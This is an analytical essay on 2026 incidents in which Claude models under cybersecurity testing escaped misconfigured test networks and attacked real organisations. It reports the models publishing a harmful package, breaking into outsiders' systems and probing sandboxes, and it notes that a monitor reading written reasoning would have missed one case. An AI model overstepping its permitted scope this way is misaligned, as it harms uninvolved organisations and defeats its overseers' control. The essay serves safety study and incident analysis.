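On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, this disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth.

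All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner. In each one, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a practice network. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfigured network gave it access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products.

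Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents involving four AI models. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped when it concluded they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system after failing to abandon its task.

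A similar problem appeared in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, although those testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Did the models fail to foresee the harm?

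In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it instead thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had kept working on the task even when this could do harm. It called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record after changing the evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions, but made it more likely to acknowledge that real harm was possible. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that were shown the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

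The model's main fault was in how it used the evidence it had, rather than a lack of foresight. A complete and certain forecast would have prevented the harm, but the model already had strong evidence and went ahead anyway. This fault could become more dangerous as agents take on newer kinds of work, because an agent that stops only when it is certain of harm will rarely stop where certainty is impossible.

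Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Anthropic added different pieces of text to the record and measured how often the model then acted against the company.

| Added text | Read data only | Went further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
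| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Instruction from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model was already treating it as real, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. The model could have considered at the start whether it had permission, but it almost never did.

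This resembles what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". The early version of Opus 4.6 is an even clearer example. The harm was not hard to foresee, but the model raised the possibility that it was attacking an outsider in only about 1% of the passages in its written reasoning, and questioned whether it had permission in none of them.

The internal research model did best because it stopped by itself. Anthropic suspects this was luck, since the model continued in most reruns from the same point.

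### What the developers did not foresee

The incidents are better evidence about the foresight of the people who built and tested the models. Before Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment. It later admitted that it had not known about the risk these early versions posed. The trouble occurred during long working sessions on networked computers, which the company's automated tests could not imitate.

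In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in its pre-release tests, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all its other earlier models. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, a situation nobody had thought to test before release. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting harmful software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8.

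Anthropic had never used a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it had seen milder recklessness before. In April it had urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse. The company foresaw the general danger but not how it would reach outsiders, much like the engineers who gave warnings before Three Mile Island.

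The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It gives its own greater uncertainty as the reason. Part of the increase comes from people noticing what they don't know, as with the untested hormonal effects in Beck's risk society.

### An uneven trend

Anthropic ran the simulated hacking exercise on eight models. It also gave them tasks in several kinds of programming that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside it.

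| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but they still did worse than the much older Opus 4.6 on the hacking exercise. Greater capability does not explain the peak at Mythos 5, since Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks taught some models to cheat, and that removing those tasks helped the later ones.

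The rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The AI system that ran the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was. But models had also written that a situation was fake while attacking real systems, so their belief isn't much reassurance.

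Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, as Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 were used equally, each failure of the new model would have to be about 13 times as harmful for the total harm to be the same. Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws, rediscovering 89.6% of 1,829 known ones compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, but that gain is small next to the 13-fold increase in harm per failure that would offset the improvement.

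Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company's safety reports, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, which makes the low rates harder to interpret. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in real work because it expects to be judged. It might also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as seems to have happened with Mythos 5.

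### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A paper from January 2026 predicted that capable AI would fail more like a badly run factory than like a determined enemy. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose four systems are each supposed to order 100 tonnes of grain. If they all order 120, the error is entirely bias. If they order 60, 80, 120 and 140, the average is right and the error is entirely variance.

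| System | Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| D | Always 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

Systems A and B are equally inaccurate. A buyer could correct A by subtracting ten from every order, but that wouldn't work for B, because its next mistake could go in either direction.

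Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about how an AI system should behave. They also trained small models to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, which let them vary a model's size while keeping the task the same.

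As the models reasoned longer or took more steps, a larger share of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, long attempts were clearly more incoherent than short ones, though about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent, or about as consistent, on the hardest ones, though this trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, as did giving the models more time to reason.

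Hägele and colleagues predicted from this that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents (due to unpredictable misbehavior)" but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, models will fail on long, difficult tasks in ways that developers find hard to anticipate, because watching a model once reveals little about what it will do next time. That would support the thesis as it applies to developers' foresight.

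The paper soon drew criticism. The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a share of error doesn't measure the error's size. A nearly perfect model can count as highly incoherent, like system C, while a rock, which always does the same thing, is perfectly coherent, like system D. The post also objects that the paper more or less assumes that no model hides its real goals. One commenter adds that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. Another, apparently one of the researchers, agrees that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

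*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and remedies. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* calls for closer scrutiny because the Hot Mess paper's forecast is likely to influence policy.

The objection about shares of error is correct, and Anthropic's incidents show why it matters. Suppose a model should never do a certain harmful thing but does it with probability p each time it attempts a task. Its bias² is p², its variance is p(1 − p), and its total error is p, so its error-incoherence (variance divided by total error) is 1 − p. If all runs of the hacking exercise count as one repeated task, Mythos 5's 82% rate gives it an incoherence of 18%, and Mythos 5.1's 33% rate gives it 67%. A model therefore scores as more of a hot mess when it does harm less often.

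The forecast looks half right so far. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks. But their behaviour was hardly random. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four attempts at its exercise, and Mythos 5 did severe harm in most of its simulated runs. Developers can find and correct consistent faults like these once they know what to test, but thinking of the test was the harder problem.

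### Were these normal accidents?

Researchers applied Perrow's theory to AI well before these incidents. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems could be prone to normal accidents. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and two colleagues argued that AI systems were already highly complex and would become tightly coupled as more of them interacted directly, so a normal accident would eventually occur.

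The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 comes closest to a normal accident, because several failures interacted. The model accidentally gave its target an address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible to finish. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. The network was open to the internet by mistake, and the model eventually went looking outside it. If the command had worked or the network had been closed, no outsider would have been affected.

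However, the system was not tightly coupled. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to notice and stop them. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such opportunity in the first thirteen seconds. Nobody had closed or watched the test network, so Perrow would probably have blamed avoidable mistakes, as he did for Bhopal and Chernobyl. Coupling could tighten if agents come to respond to one another without human approval, as Bianchi and his colleagues expected.

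Perrow's account of how safety devices can cause accidents fits better, because the harm came from a safety test. Companies run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it, and they switch off its safeguards to measure its full ability.

Anthropic also checked whether its current monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Like a backup pump that shares a fault with the main pump, a monitor adds little protection if the same argument misleads both it and the model it is watching.

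*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applies the ideas of Perrow and Beck to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had left one another notes on message boards, and Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was behind it. The article argues that such accidents are inevitable in complex technological systems and that society should learn from them rather than ban the experiments that cause them.

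The article uses "normal accident" loosely, without identifying which failures interacted or showing that the system was tightly coupled. It quotes an OpenAI executive's description of agents that operated "undetected for weeks", which suggests there was plenty of time to intervene. It also claims that Perrow never considered whether people might prefer the cost of an accident to the cost of redesigning a technology, but he weighed those costs when he recommended keeping chemical plants.

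FAI mentions Beck mainly for his general picture of a society that produces its own risks, such as microplastics. His idea of organized irresponsibility is more useful here. The outside partner built Anthropic's exercises, Anthropic ran them, the network setup left the internet open, and the instructions set no limits. The organisations the models attacked had no part in these decisions. Unlike in the earlier example of the river polluters, Anthropic could trace what had happened. It notified those affected and now sets requirements for its partners.

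The article is stronger on how people learn from accidents. It compares the attack with the Morris worm of November 1988, a program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the internet. An error in the code made it spread much faster than he expected, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Five weeks later the United States announced a computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time staff. A wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to build, and FAI doubts people will have that long to prepare for AI agents.

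This is Wildavsky's case for trial and error, which depends on people finding out about the errors. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The company had begun looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the incident. It later scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. FAI describes disclosure by AI companies as still largely voluntary, so similar incidents may remain in records that nobody has searched.
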